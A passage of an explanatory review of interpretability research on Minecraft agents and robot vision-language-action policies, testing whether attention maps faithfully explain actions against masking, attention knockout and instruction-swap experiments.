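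Small changes in probability can also add up over time. Baker and colleagues note that gathering one log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If a removal lowered the probability of attacking from 99.9% to 99% in every frame, the chance of completing all 60 would fall from 94% to 55%.

Watching the agent play avoids having to choose a measure, but it takes many episodes because VPT picks its actions at random according to their probabilities. In one early trial, Jucys and colleagues gave the agent enough logs to make a crafting table. It picked them up, dropped them and went looking for trees. The researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this happen again, so a single video, with or without an attention map, could have been very misleading about how the agent behaves.

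### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues found the most serious error they reported in VPT by testing a known weakness of vision models, not by reading the agent's attention weights. Vision models often recognise objects by spurious cues, so the researchers guessed that the agent might confuse a villager in brown clothes with a tree trunk. They first looked for villagers who happened to be under leaves. The agent sometimes attacked them, but stopped when the villagers ran away.

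The researchers therefore built the scene themselves. They replaced the trunk of a tree with a villager, put leaves and logs above it and held it in place with four invisible blocks. Killing the villager takes about 20 punches, and the agent did so in roughly 30% of episodes. In one of those episodes, it then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree, but the inventory was empty.

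Jucys and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. The inventory check supports the idea that VPT treated the villager as a tree, but it is less clear which cue was responsible, because they do not report changing the villager's clothes or removing the leaves and logs separately. The agent may have responded mainly to the leaves and attacked whatever stood where a trunk should be.

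VPT's attention weights could not have shown this confusion, because each weight applies to a whole frame, and the villager and the leaves are in the same frame. Gradient saliency maps show locations within a frame, but they would not have given a clear warning either. When a real tree and the villager were both in view, the maps highlighted the tree slightly more, although the agent usually went for the villager.

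Jucys and colleagues also tried a simple fix, blocking any attack with a probability below 99%. The agent stopped punching the air and left the villager alone. It still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then it got stuck trying to dig through the grass and couldn't complete its task. This preliminary trial suggests that the agent needs some of its less certain attacks.

### What tests of newer agents add

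All these results come from one trained copy of VPT, and Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat. Retraining the network from a different random starting point might change both its attention patterns and its response to the villager. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, a version of VPT that follows written instructions, and it spent several minutes destroying a house when told to chop trees in a village.

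Newer game-playing agents have not yet been tested more thoroughly than this. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) examines the attention of an agent that beats the best human players at a strategy game in which each side must find the other's hidden base. Most of the agent's 56 attention heads had no clear interpretation, but one seemed to track where the enemy base might be. After first contact with the enemy and before the base was visible, this head put its highest weight on the correct one of 64 board patches on 32% of turns, and on that patch or a neighbouring one on 79%. Random guesses would have been right 1.6% and 12% of the time.

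This is better evidence than a sensible-looking heatmap, because the researchers compared the weights with a location the agent could not see. But as Straka and colleagues say, it does not establish the head's causal role. The weights also belong to the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning, so they may have little effect on where the agent sends its army.

Other studies test what agents rely on without testing their attention maps. *Optimus-2* (2025), which presents a Minecraft agent that uses VPT's action component, reports that removing the agent's history modules lowered performance by an average of 36%. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), Yue, Salia and colleagues trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate people playing video games. Such models can learn to rely on their previous actions or on screen elements that merely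 accompany the right action. Yue and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data relied on these cues less, but they did not test for a mistake like VPT's attack on the villager.

Studies of robots have come closer to testing whether particular past frames matter. *NativeMEM* (2026) plots a robot policy's attention to stored moments and concludes that the policy attends to relevant ones, much as Jucys and colleagues read VPT's key frames. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) changes the remembered video while keeping the current observation the same. In one task, the robot had to remember which cover hid a red block. Masking the frames that showed the block being covered made the robot choose the wrong cover, while masking irrelevant frames had no effect. When the researchers substituted frames from another recording, the robot chose the cover shown there.

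The substitution is especially informative because the robot's choice followed the content of the new memory. Resetting VPT's memory could have disrupted its play in many ways, so that result does not show what information the agent was using. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its tests of robot policies. It replaces stored history and checks whether the robot keeps approaching one target, instead of counting any change in movement.

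Attention to recent frames may also add little to what the current frame already shows. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied Octo-Small, a robot policy that receives only the current and previous frames. Its internal signals contained information about the previous frame, but almost none that the current frame lacked. Replacing the signals from the previous frame had a significantly larger effect on the action when the current frame was completely black, but not when it was blurred or partly covered. Blocking attention to the previous frame gave a similar pattern across the network's layers. In CronusVLA, a policy with a different design, blacking out the current frame reduced the influence of past frames instead.

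VPT has a much longer memory and needs it, so these results may not apply to the agent as a whole. But its last three or four frames cover at most a fifth of a second and often look nearly identical, so their large weights could overstate how much they contribute.

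## A robot arm: attention scores compared with the effect of masking the image

Masking part of a camera image and rerunning a robot policy shows how much that part affects the robot's next movement. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, compared a map of influence made this way with an attention map from the same policy. The attention map gave some information about what affected the robot's movements, but less than the masking map did. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison favoured masking and used attention from an early stage of the network.

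### Where attention occurs in π0.5

The policy was π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that, like most robot policies, learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. It processes an observation in three stages:

1. A vision encoder divides each camera image into patches and turns each patch into a token.
2. A language model combines these tokens with the words of the instruction.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a sequence of movements.

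The first two stages form a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The action expert has 18 layers and produces 50 actions at a time, according to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026). *π0.5* (2025) explains that the action expert reads from the vision-language model but sends no information back.

All three stages use attention, so an "attention map" of π0.5 could mean several things. Zhang and colleagues took the last layer of the vision encoder, averaged its heads, and added up the attention that each patch receives from all the others:

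*attention score of patch i = Σⱼ āⱼᵢ*

At this stage, the network has not yet combined the image with the instruction, so the map would be the same whether the instruction was to close the jar or to pick up the cup beside it. This makes the map a weak candidate for explaining an action. Adding up the attention each patch receives may also highlight attention sinks in the background. Attention from action tokens to image tokens would have been a fairer choice, and researchers have tested it on π0.5 with attention knockout.

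### How the masking score works

Zhang and colleagues compute their masking score, the Interventional Significance Score, as follows:

1. Lay a 7 by 7 grid over the image and keep each cell with a probability of 0.3.
2. Blur the remaining cells and run the policy on the altered image.
3. Square the difference between the new action and the original one.
4. Repeat this with 100 random masks, and average the result for each patch over the masks that blurred it.

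In symbols, the score of patch *i* is

*score(i) = 1 / (N(1 − p)) × Σₖ (1 − mₖᵢ) ‖aₖ − a‖²*

Here *N* is the number of masks, *p* is the probability of keeping a cell, *a* is the original action and *aₖ* is the action under mask *k*. The number *mₖᵢ* is 1 if the mask keeps the patch and 0 if it blurs it. With these settings, about 70 of the 100 masks blur any given patch. (One table in the paper calls 0.3 the mask ratio, which suggests the reverse, but the algorithm treats it as the probability of keeping a cell.)

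Hiding many places at once can reveal joint effects that blur saliency misses. If either of two objects is enough to produce an action, both get higher scores than an irrelevant patch because random masks often blur them together. But these masks blur most of each image, so the policy is more likely to be responding to the blur itself.

The scores also aren't necessarily zero for patches that have no effect. Suppose only patch A affects the action, and blurring it always produces a squared change of 4. A then scores 4. Patch B has no effect, but about 70% of the masks that blur B also blur A, so B scores about 2.8. The ranking is right, but B looks more than half as important as A. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to rank patches.

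Squared change is a sensible measure when a policy's actions cluster around a single average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well when the robot could pass an obstacle on either side. The action expert also starts from random numbers, so a fair comparison needs the same starting numbers for every mask. The paper does not discuss this.

### Maps and actions when the background changes

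Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 further on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks, such as closing a jar and opening a drawer. It succeeded in 59% of attempts at those 18 tasks and 24% of attempts at 23 new ones.

The simulator labels each part of the image as the robot, something relevant to the task (an object or a supporting surface), or irrelevant background. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers changed only the background, by adding texture, warping it or blurring random patches. They measured how closely the change in each map followed the change in the predicted action. In a separate test, they added random noise to the background and measured how similar the maps stayed. As another baseline, they used the token norm, the length of each patch's vector at the end of the vision encoder.

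| Map | Correlation with action change, for the three background changes | Similarity under noise |
|---|---|---|
| Masking score | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 | 0.995 |
| Attention | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 | 0.959 |
| Token norm | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.999 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. By that measure, changes in the masking map account for 41% to 61% of the variation in action change, and changes in the attention map account for 24% to 41%.

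Some of this agreement probably arises because a stronger distortion of the background would change both the action and almost any map computed from the image. Even the token norm reached correlations of 0.33 to 0.47. Attention's correlations were about 0.16 higher in all three tests, and this margin is better evidence that attention carries real information than the correlations alone. Comparing the change in action with the change in pixels would have provided a direct control.

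The masking score has a built-in advantage in this test because both the score and the test measure changes in the predicted action. The blurred-patch version of the test also reuses the score's procedure, with the same grid and probability of keeping a cell.

The test also does not check whether either map highlights the right patches, since a map could highlight the wrong ones and still change whenever the action does. A more informative test would hide the patches that each map ranks highest, using something other than blur, and compare the effects on the action. The researchers did not change the task objects, so the results do not show which map better reflects the policy's dependence on the jar or the cup.

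The noise test adds little evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 200 episodes they had selected because noise over the whole image barely changed the action. A faithful map should stay stable in such episodes, but so would a map unrelated to the action. The token norm was the most stable of the three but did worst in the other test.

Cosine similarity can also be high when two maps rank patches differently. It is 1 when the maps have the same proportions. If one map gives two patches scores of 10 and 11 and another gives them 11 and 10, the cosine similarity is 0.995, although the rankings are opposite. Irrelevant patches still get substantial masking scores, so two masking maps can easily have a high cosine similarity.

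These comparisons concern one policy and its predicted actions on recorded frames. They do not show whether the robot would have completed the task with part of the image hidden. *VLA-Trace* (2026) tests this by masking regions throughout an episode.

### Influence from the background and task success

The masking score may still help identify policies that rely on the wrong things. Zhang and colleagues select the highest-scoring places in the image and calculate what fraction of them lie on irrelevant background:

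*background share = top-scoring places on the background / all top-scoring places*

The paper defines the Nuisance Mass Ratio as the share of patches above the cutoff that lie on the background. If 20 patches are above the cutoff and 5 of them lie on the background, the ratio is 0.25. Each patch counts equally, regardless of how much influence it had.

Across all 41 tasks, those with a higher background share tended to have a lower success rate (correlation −0.77). The researchers tried five cutoffs, from the top 1% to the top 20%, and highlighted the top 10% because the correlation was strongest there. They describe the correlations at the other cutoffs as slightly weaker, so choosing the best one probably exaggerates the relationship only a little.

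The correlation is based on 205 data points, but they come from only 41 tasks, each tested with five random seeds. Several tasks had the same success rate with every seed, so the evidence is closer to 41 independent observations than to 205.

Familiarity could explain part of the pattern, because the policy may both succeed more often and depend less on the background in tasks it has practised. Zhang and colleagues report the correlation only for familiar and new tasks together. Tasks in which familiarity and success did not go together would help to test this explanation. For example, the policy never placed cups on a holder, although it had trained on that task, but it took a USB stick out of a computer in 98% of attempts without having trained on that task. If the background share was high for the cups and low for the USB stick, familiarity could not be the whole explanation.

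They also do not report how well the share of *attention* on the background predicts success. The −0.77 therefore supports using the masking score as a warning sign, but does not show that the score gives better warnings than attention.

A low share of top-scoring places on the background is a good sign in a policy, but it isn't evidence that a map is accurate. In the jar-closing task, Zhang and colleagues favour the masking map partly on plausibility, because it concentrates on the gripper and the lid while attention spreads over the background. In their masking maps, 24% to 56% of the top-scoring places in the front camera's view were on the background, depending on the disturbance, compared with 2% to 15% in the wrist camera's view. If those figures are right, the policy did depend partly on the background, and an accurate map would have to show that.

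### What masking costs

An ordinary run of the policy takes 0.079 seconds, while an analysis with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, about 66 times as long. Attention weights require no extra runs because the network already computes them.

In these experiments, the robot needed a new prediction every 0.4 seconds, so one analysis took as long as 13 predictions. Using 50 masks would halve the time but would still be too slow to stop a movement in progress. The analysis is practical after a failure. Analysing every prediction in a 30-second episode would take about six and a half minutes, and Zhang and colleagues save time by analysing only some frames and interpolating between them.

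### Training attention to follow influence

If training could make attention match influence, people would get the benefit of masking at almost no cost while the robot is running. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, come close to this idea, although their aim is better performance. They first train π0.5 on demonstrations, then freeze it and hide parts of its input. They mask whole camera views and blur small blocks of four patches, and measure how much worse the policy becomes at predicting the demonstrator's action:

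*r(S) = L(image with S hidden) − L(original image)*

*L* is the prediction error and *S* is the hidden region. Everything else stays the same, including the random numbers that the action expert starts from. A small additional network, the gaze head, learns to predict these results from an unaltered image. Zhu and colleagues then resume training the policy with an extra term that pulls its attention towards the gaze head's output:

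*total loss = L + λ ‖α − g‖²*

Here *α* is the attention from action tokens to image patches, *g* is the predicted gaze, and *λ* sets the strength of the pull. Unlike the attention that Zhang and colleagues tested, *α* is part of the computation that produces the action.

The method was tested on a real robot with four tasks that allow almost no error: inserting a straw, inserting a hose, joining LEGO bricks and plugging in a 24-pin connector. Success rose from 154 of 200 trials to 183. The share of attention inside boxes that people had drawn around the relevant regions rose from 16.3% to 35.7%.

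Badly chosen attention targets can damage a policy. When Zhu and colleagues trained the gaze head without the hidden-region measurements, its output became nearly uniform. With attention pulled towards this nearly uniform target, the policy's success rate on two of the tasks was 37.5%, compared with 92.5% for the full method.

But none of these tests shows that the new attention maps are faithful, because agreement with hand-drawn boxes measures plausibility and the success rate measures performance. To test faithfulness, the researchers would have to hide regions from the *retrained* policy and check whether its attention now predicts the effects better than before. They did measure the retrained policy's dependence on each region when they repeated the whole procedure for several rounds on the LEGO task, but they compared the results only with the boxes and the success rate.

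The test might fail because the extra term rewards the network for having certain attention weights, regardless of their effect. Suppose a patch has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 6, so it contributes 0.6 to the weighted sum. Training could raise the weight to 0.6 and lower the value to 1. The patch would then look six times as bright but still contribute 0.6.

The target also differs slightly from influence. Zhang and colleagues measure how far masking moves the policy's action, while Zhu and colleagues measure how much further it moves the action from the demonstrator's. If a shiny plate misleads the policy, hiding the plate may reduce the error, so the plate gets a negative result even though it strongly affects the action. Attention trained this way could leave out the distractions that someone investigating a failure needs to see.

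Zhu and colleagues describe their measurements as estimates of relevance rather than strong causal effects, and they warn that the retrained policy can inherit the first policy's biases.

### Attention heads for objects, geometry and skill

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedVLA*, choose the targets in advance. They add supervised attention heads to π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and give them three jobs:

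- **Object heads** learn to attend to the object the robot should grasp or the place where it should put it.
- **Skill heads** learn to produce outputs from which a simple classifier can tell the current stage of the task, such as picking or placing.
- **Depth heads** can attend only to features from a separate network that estimates distance.

Only the object heads have a target for their attention weights. Other AI models outline the relevant object in each training video, and people check the outlines. The training objective then penalises attention that falls elsewhere:

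*L_object = −log(share of attention on the object)*

Jia and colleagues report shares of roughly 8% before training and 84% after, which correspond to penalties of about 2.5 and 0.17. The patch with the most attention was on the object 2.2% of the time before training and 84.7% after.

The success rate also rose on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies conditions such as lighting, camera angle and object layout. It went from 68.2% to 73.4% with object heads alone and to 75.4% with all three kinds. On two real robots, it rose from 55.8% to 75.8% when the objects moved slightly, and from 44.2% to 67.5% when the researchers added distracting objects.

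To find out whether attention to objects caused the improvement, they trained versions of the policy with the object's share of attention pushed towards 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. As the share rose from 25% to 100%, success on the layout tests rose from 61.3% to 74.6%. (A figure caption gives the upper value as 77.4%.)

By the same measure, the original π0 had 26.5% of its attention on the object or gripper, and it succeeded in 69.6% of the layout tests. The version trained towards 25% therefore had about the same share, but its success rate was eight points lower. Something other than the share must have changed, perhaps because holding attention at a fixed level interferes with learning the task. Like the comparison of Atari agents trained with different queries, this comparison concerns how well policies learn.

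Jia and colleagues put the depth heads through a stronger test by replacing the depth features with random noise. Success on the layout tests fell from 76.7% to 15.6%. But π0 without any depth heads succeeded in 69.6% of these tests, so the noise must have disrupted the policy as well as removing the depth information. The fall therefore overstates how much the robot needs that information.

Jia and colleagues report no comparable test of the object heads. They did not hide the highlighted object, block attention to it or replace its content in the trained policy. The design makes such a test especially important, because it leaves π0's original attention in place and adds the supervised heads alongside it:

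*output = original attention + Z(supervised attention)*

*Z* is a learned layer that starts at zero, so the new supervised heads have no effect when training begins. The original heads still have access to the whole image. A policy's object map could therefore look perfect but have little influence on the movement, either because *Z* is small or because the original heads' signal is strong. Setting *Z* to zero in the trained policy would show how much the supervised heads contribute as a group.

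### Human gaze as a target

In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded where 20 operators looked while controlling a robot through its own cameras. They then trained π0.5 so that its attention from the instruction to the image matched these recordings. Average success over 18 real tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze Prompts*, used a similar training term on π0. Success rose on four tasks but fell on two, from 42% to 20% for folding a towel and from 16% to 8% for clearing a table. They took the term's strength from earlier research that used artificial gaze, so a different strength might have worked better.

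When training directly rewards agreement between the attention map and human gaze, that agreement is no longer even weak evidence about how the policy works.

Zhou and colleagues got better results with a different method, which draws a crosshair on the camera image where a separate network predicts a person would look. The average success rate over the six tasks rose from 26.3% to 56.0%. The crosshair's effect is easy to test because it is part of the input. When they removed it from the images given to a policy trained with it, the success rate at stacking bowls fell from 72% to 58%.

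*GuidedAttention* (Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues, 2026) also lets people change a policy's attention. The policy marks important points in the camera image, then uses them to compute the robot's movements. A user can correct the points at the start of a run, and a tracking system carries the corrections forward. Moving one point and watching whether the robot reaches for the new place would directly test whether the marked points guide its movements.

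## Robot policies: blocking attention and changing the instruction

Zhang and colleagues took their attention map from π0.5's vision encoder. *VLA-Trace* tests a later stage, the attention from action tokens to the image, by blocking it. It compares π0.5 with OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot policy that generates movements one token at a time, as a language model generates text.

Both policies were trained on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In the Spatial, Object and LIBERO-10 suites, each scene generally corresponds to one task. In the Goal suite, the tasks share a scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction.

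### Where the action tokens attend

At each step of the LIBERO-10 tasks, the researchers averaged the attention from all action tokens to each image patch. The simulator records which patches show the robot and the task objects, so the researchers could score the attention maps instead of judging them by eye. Those patches received 63% of the attention in π0.5 and 59% in OpenVLA. The patch with the most attention was one of them 63% of the time in π0.5 and 96% in OpenVLA.

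The maps also changed during the task. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention shifted from the stove to the pot.

These maps are weak evidence that the policy follows the instruction, though a person would probably find them convincing. The scores count the robot's gripper as well as the objects, and the gripper moves from the stove to the pot in any successful run, so a policy that had memorised the sequence could produce the same shift in attention. The 63% and 59% would also be easier to interpret alongside the share of the image that the robot and objects fill, because uniform attention would score exactly that share.

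### Blocking one connection at a time

Attention knockout changes the scores before the softmax:

*weights = softmax(scores + M)*

*M* is 0 for an open connection and −∞ for a blocked one. The exponential of −∞ is 0, so the softmax gives a blocked token no weight and divides its share among the others, which makes a knockout an erasure test with rescaling.

*VLA-Trace* blocks attention from the action tokens to the image, from the action tokens to the text, and between the image and the instruction. The table shows success rates in percent, each from 200 episodes.

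| Policy and blocked connection | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5: none | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5: action to image | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| π0.5: action to all text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5: action to instruction only | 86.0 | 97.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| π0.5: between image and instruction | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5: between image and instruction, and action to all text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
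| OpenVLA: none | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA: action to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA: action to all text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

π0.5 almost always failed when its action tokens could not attend to the image. OpenVLA still succeeded in 44% of Spatial episodes, compared with 75.5% normally. Yet OpenVLA has the sharper map, with its brightest patch nearly always on the robot or a task object. In the Spatial suite, the policy with the sharper map depended less on the connection that the map depicts.

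OpenVLA can do this because image information also reaches the action through the prompt. The prompt comes after the image patches, so its tokens can attend to the image, and the action tokens can then attend to the prompt. The same mixing across layers makes attention maps of language models hard to read. A map of action-to-image attention leaves out the image information that arrives through the prompt.

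This comparison is limited because the researchers measured the maps on LIBERO-10, where both policies needed the direct connection. The same knockout reduced OpenVLA's success there from 58% to 1%. The knockout also blocks every image patch at once, so it shows that the connection mattered but not whether the bright patches mattered more than the dark ones.

### Why "text" and "instruction" give different answers

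Blocking attention to all text lowered π0.5's score by an average of 13.8 points, with most of the loss on LIBERO-10. That text consists of the instruction, a start-of-text marker and a newline. Blocking only the instruction lowered the score by an average of 1.3 points, while blocking only the marker and the newline lowered it by 8.5.

The first result may not show that π0.5 uses its instruction during long tasks, because most of the damage seems to come from blocking two tokens that contain no information about the task. These tokens may be attention sinks, which would explain why blocking them does so much damage.

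π0.5 may still use its instruction even though blocking attention to it causes only a small loss. The image tokens can attend to the instruction before the action tokens attend to them, so information from the instruction can still reach the action tokens indirectly. Researchers have to block both the direct and indirect routes to cut π0.5 off from its instruction completely.

On LIBERO-10, blocking attention between the image and the instruction reduced success to 0%, but blocking attention from the action tokens to the text as well raised it to 71.5%. Text tokens computed without the image probably contained something unfamiliar, which disrupted any action token that attended to them. A success rate of zero after blocking attention can therefore mean that the policy received harmful input, not that it lost something it needed.

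For OpenVLA, the researchers blocked the whole prompt, including the fixed question around the instruction. Its drop to 0% could have come from losing the instruction, the question, or the image information that both had absorbed.

The researchers describe a knockout as a test of what the policy needs under one intervention. They warn against equating the failures it causes with those that happen naturally in unfamiliar conditions, and they leave it to later work to test what is *sufficient* for an action.

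### Hiding the objects

*VLA-Trace* also hides parts of the image throughout an episode. When the researchers painted over the task objects in the background colour, π0.5's average success rate fell from 87% to 10%. It fell by 46 points when they made the objects black and by 29 when they turned them into a mosaic. Painting over the gripper in the background colour lowered success by 53 points, but making it black lowered it by only 7, presumably because a black shape still shows where the gripper is.

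OpenVLA's success rate fell by 48 points when the task objects disappeared into the background, and fell to nearly zero when the whole robot disappeared. Blacking out the background lowered the success rate by 25 points for π0.5 and 30 for OpenVLA, while a mosaic background lowered it by only 8 and 3.

So the attention maps correctly show that these policies need to see the robot and the objects. But a robot that ignores its instruction also needs to see the object it picks up. Hiding that object stops the robot whether or not it follows the instruction, so this test can't show why the robot chose the object.

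### How much the scene gives away

With both routes blocked, the instruction could not affect π0.5's movements, yet the model still completed 71.5% of LIBERO-10 episodes. Two other studies removed the instruction more simply. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) left it out, and *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with random sentences like "Find the rusty umbrella and bring it to the volcano". The table shows how often π0.5 completed the original task.

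| How the instruction was removed | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attention routes blocked (*VLA-Trace*) | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| No instruction (Fang and colleagues) | 71.6 | 10.2 | 68.2 | 56.6 |
| Random sentence (Jiang and colleagues) | 78.6 | 11.7 | 66.4 | 64.9 |

The three interventions are very different, so their close agreement makes the knockout result much more credible. In Goal, all three rates are close to 10%, the score a robot would get if it always performed the same one of the ten tasks.

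Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, went further and trained a policy on LIBERO without any instructions. It succeeded in 86.0% of LIBERO-10 episodes, 90.2% of Spatial and 99.6% of Object, but only 9.8% of Goal. They explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

*I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)*

The left side is how much the instruction *ℓ* reveals about the action *a* once the image *v* is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is when only the image is known. If ten tasks are equally likely in a scene, the right side is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If a scene always has the same task, the right side is 0, and the instruction doesn't help a policy imitate the demonstrations.

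Lian and colleagues conclude that training on such data prevents a policy from learning to depend on language. This is a little too strong, because the inequality describes the data, and a policy may keep some language ability from its earlier training. But the inequality does explain why imitation does so little to train the policy to use its instructions.

The attention maps in *VLA-Trace* cannot show whether the policies follow instructions, because in most LIBERO-10 scenes the instruction names the same object that the demonstrators always handled there. A policy could attend to that object whether or not it uses the instruction.

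### Asking for a different object

Telling the two policies apart requires an instruction that conflicts with what the scene suggests. *VLA-Trace* tested seven edited instructions. Replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" reduced the success rate from 75% to 30%, while naming a red mug instead of a white one raised it from 75% to 100%. The researchers conclude that text has a limited influence on the action. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing which object counted as a success, because a high rate could mean that the robot followed the new instruction or that it ignored it.

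Jiang and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by counting both outcomes. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, in LIBERO-Object and on real robots. In simulation, they also tested FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn both to act and to predict how the scene will change. The table shows percentages of trials.

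| Policy | Setting | Requested object: approached | Requested object: task completed | Original object: approached | Original object: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
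| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

Each simulated object appeared in the training data, so unfamiliar objects don't explain the robots' behavior. The robots usually carried out the old task competently, so an observer who hadn't heard the new instruction would have counted the attempt as a success.

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, for this kind of failure. It assigns 50 new tasks to LIBERO scenes, including some with objects absent from the LIBERO training data, and records whether the gripper touches the requested object and the object from the original task. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the original one in 65.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%. On the ten tasks that change only which object is requested, π0.5 touched the requested object 11.4% of the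 time, close to the 13.0% that Jiang and colleagues found.

Fang and colleagues tested whether the robots failed because they could not understand or perform the new tasks. They removed the original task's object from the scene and gave the same new instructions. Across three policies, contact with the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and success rose from 20% to 40%. Some of the gain may come from having one fewer object to touch by accident. Even so, the policies were evidently better able to follow the instructions than their behaviour in the full scenes suggested.

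Even a small amount of training data that breaks the link between scene and task can help. In one real scene, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on twenty demonstrations of one task and none of putting the cup in a basket, and it failed all ten trials of the basket task. With two demonstrations of the basket task, it succeeded in eight. The gain was smaller for other tasks, such as picking the left one of three identical cups, where successes rose from zero to four.

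### A map that gave the right warning

Jiang and colleagues also examined attention from the name of the requested object to the image. In their example, they changed π0.5's instruction from picking up the tomato sauce to picking up the BBQ sauce. Attention from the words "BBQ sauce" stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot still picked up the tomato sauce.

In this case the attention map correctly signalled the failure. Someone who saw that the words "BBQ sauce" attended to the tomato sauce would have had good reason to stop the robot.

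But the problem was visible only because the instruction had changed. Under the original instruction, attention from "tomato sauce" fell on the tomato sauce and the robot picked it up, which looks like a robot doing as it was told. The same robot then picked it up when told to do something else. **Attention on the right object is therefore compatible with ignoring the instruction.**

Jiang and colleagues present this as a single representative case and say that it does not establish a causal role for attention. They do not report how often the map stays on the original object, or how often it moves to the requested object and the robot still picks up the wrong one. Those rates are needed to judge whether the map is useful for predicting failure. π0.5 approached the original object in 86.5% of these trials, so predicting failure every time would be right in most of them.

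The map also shows a different connection from the maps in *VLA-Trace*, which show attention from action tokens to the image. If π0.5 reaches for the tomato sauce, its action tokens may well attend to the tomato sauce. A map of that attention would be a fair guide to where the robot is about to go, but it wouldn't explain why the robot chose the tomato sauce.

Measuring the attention on the instruction itself doesn't settle the matter. Using the weighted-vector approach of Kobayashi and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues added up what each kind of token contributes to the action tokens:

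*share of token j = ‖eⱼ‖ / Σₖ ‖eₖ‖*

Here *eⱼ* is the sum of token *j*'s weighted value vectors over all layers and heads. Instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the total in π0.5 on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot, and under 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. A quarter is not negligible, though Jiang and colleagues call these contributions weak. *VLA-Trace* blocked the direct connection from the action tokens to the instruction in π0.5, and the success rate fell by only 1.3 points. Instruction tokens can evidently contribute a sizable share of the sum without determining whether the robot succeeds.

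### Information that the network has but does not act on

The policies' internal signals do reflect the change of instruction. Jiang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on π0.5's internal signals at the instruction tokens, and these identified the requested object almost perfectly. This is not very surprising, because those tokens include the object's name. The result shows that the information was still present, but the policy may still have failed to connect the name with an object in the image.

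*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a similar gap in π0.5. The study's conference abstract describes the language pathway as "read but not used". The researchers gave the policy correct, empty and altered prompts, including ones that named the wrong object. A linear classifier could identify the kind of prompt from activity in a late layer with 99.3% accuracy, yet the policy's success rate hardly changed. In the Object suite, it was 77.4% with the correct prompt, 77.0% with an empty one and 74.2% with one that named the wrong object.

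That phrase is too strong, because the classifier distinguished kinds of prompt, and telling an empty prompt from a full sentence does not require information about which object the sentence names. The full paper finds that language matters a great deal when several goals share a scene. With a wrong prompt in the Goal suite, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 100% to 10% and the GR00T model from 97% to 0%.

The paper reports two incompatible success rates for π0.5 in the Goal suite with an empty prompt, 80% in one table and 0% in another. The 80% figure is hard to believe because a robot cannot reliably choose among tasks in the same scene without being told which one to do, and the three other studies of missing instructions all found success rates of about 10%.

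The researchers also recorded π0.5's internal activations during a successful run and inserted them into a run with an empty prompt. The robot then moved almost identically to the first run, which they interpret as evidence that vision dominates language. But the recorded run had the correct prompt, so the inserted activations could contain information from the instruction as well as the image. The experiment therefore shows that these activations control the movement, but it doesn't show that the visual information in them is responsible.

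A more direct way to see whether the instruction affects the action is to compute the action twice. Fang and colleagues run the policy with the instruction and without it, then exaggerate the difference:

*a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)*

With ω set to 1.5, π0.5 touched the requested object in 40.5% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%. A separate policy trained without language estimated *a_without* better and raised the figure to 46.3%. The extra computation increased the time per prediction from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

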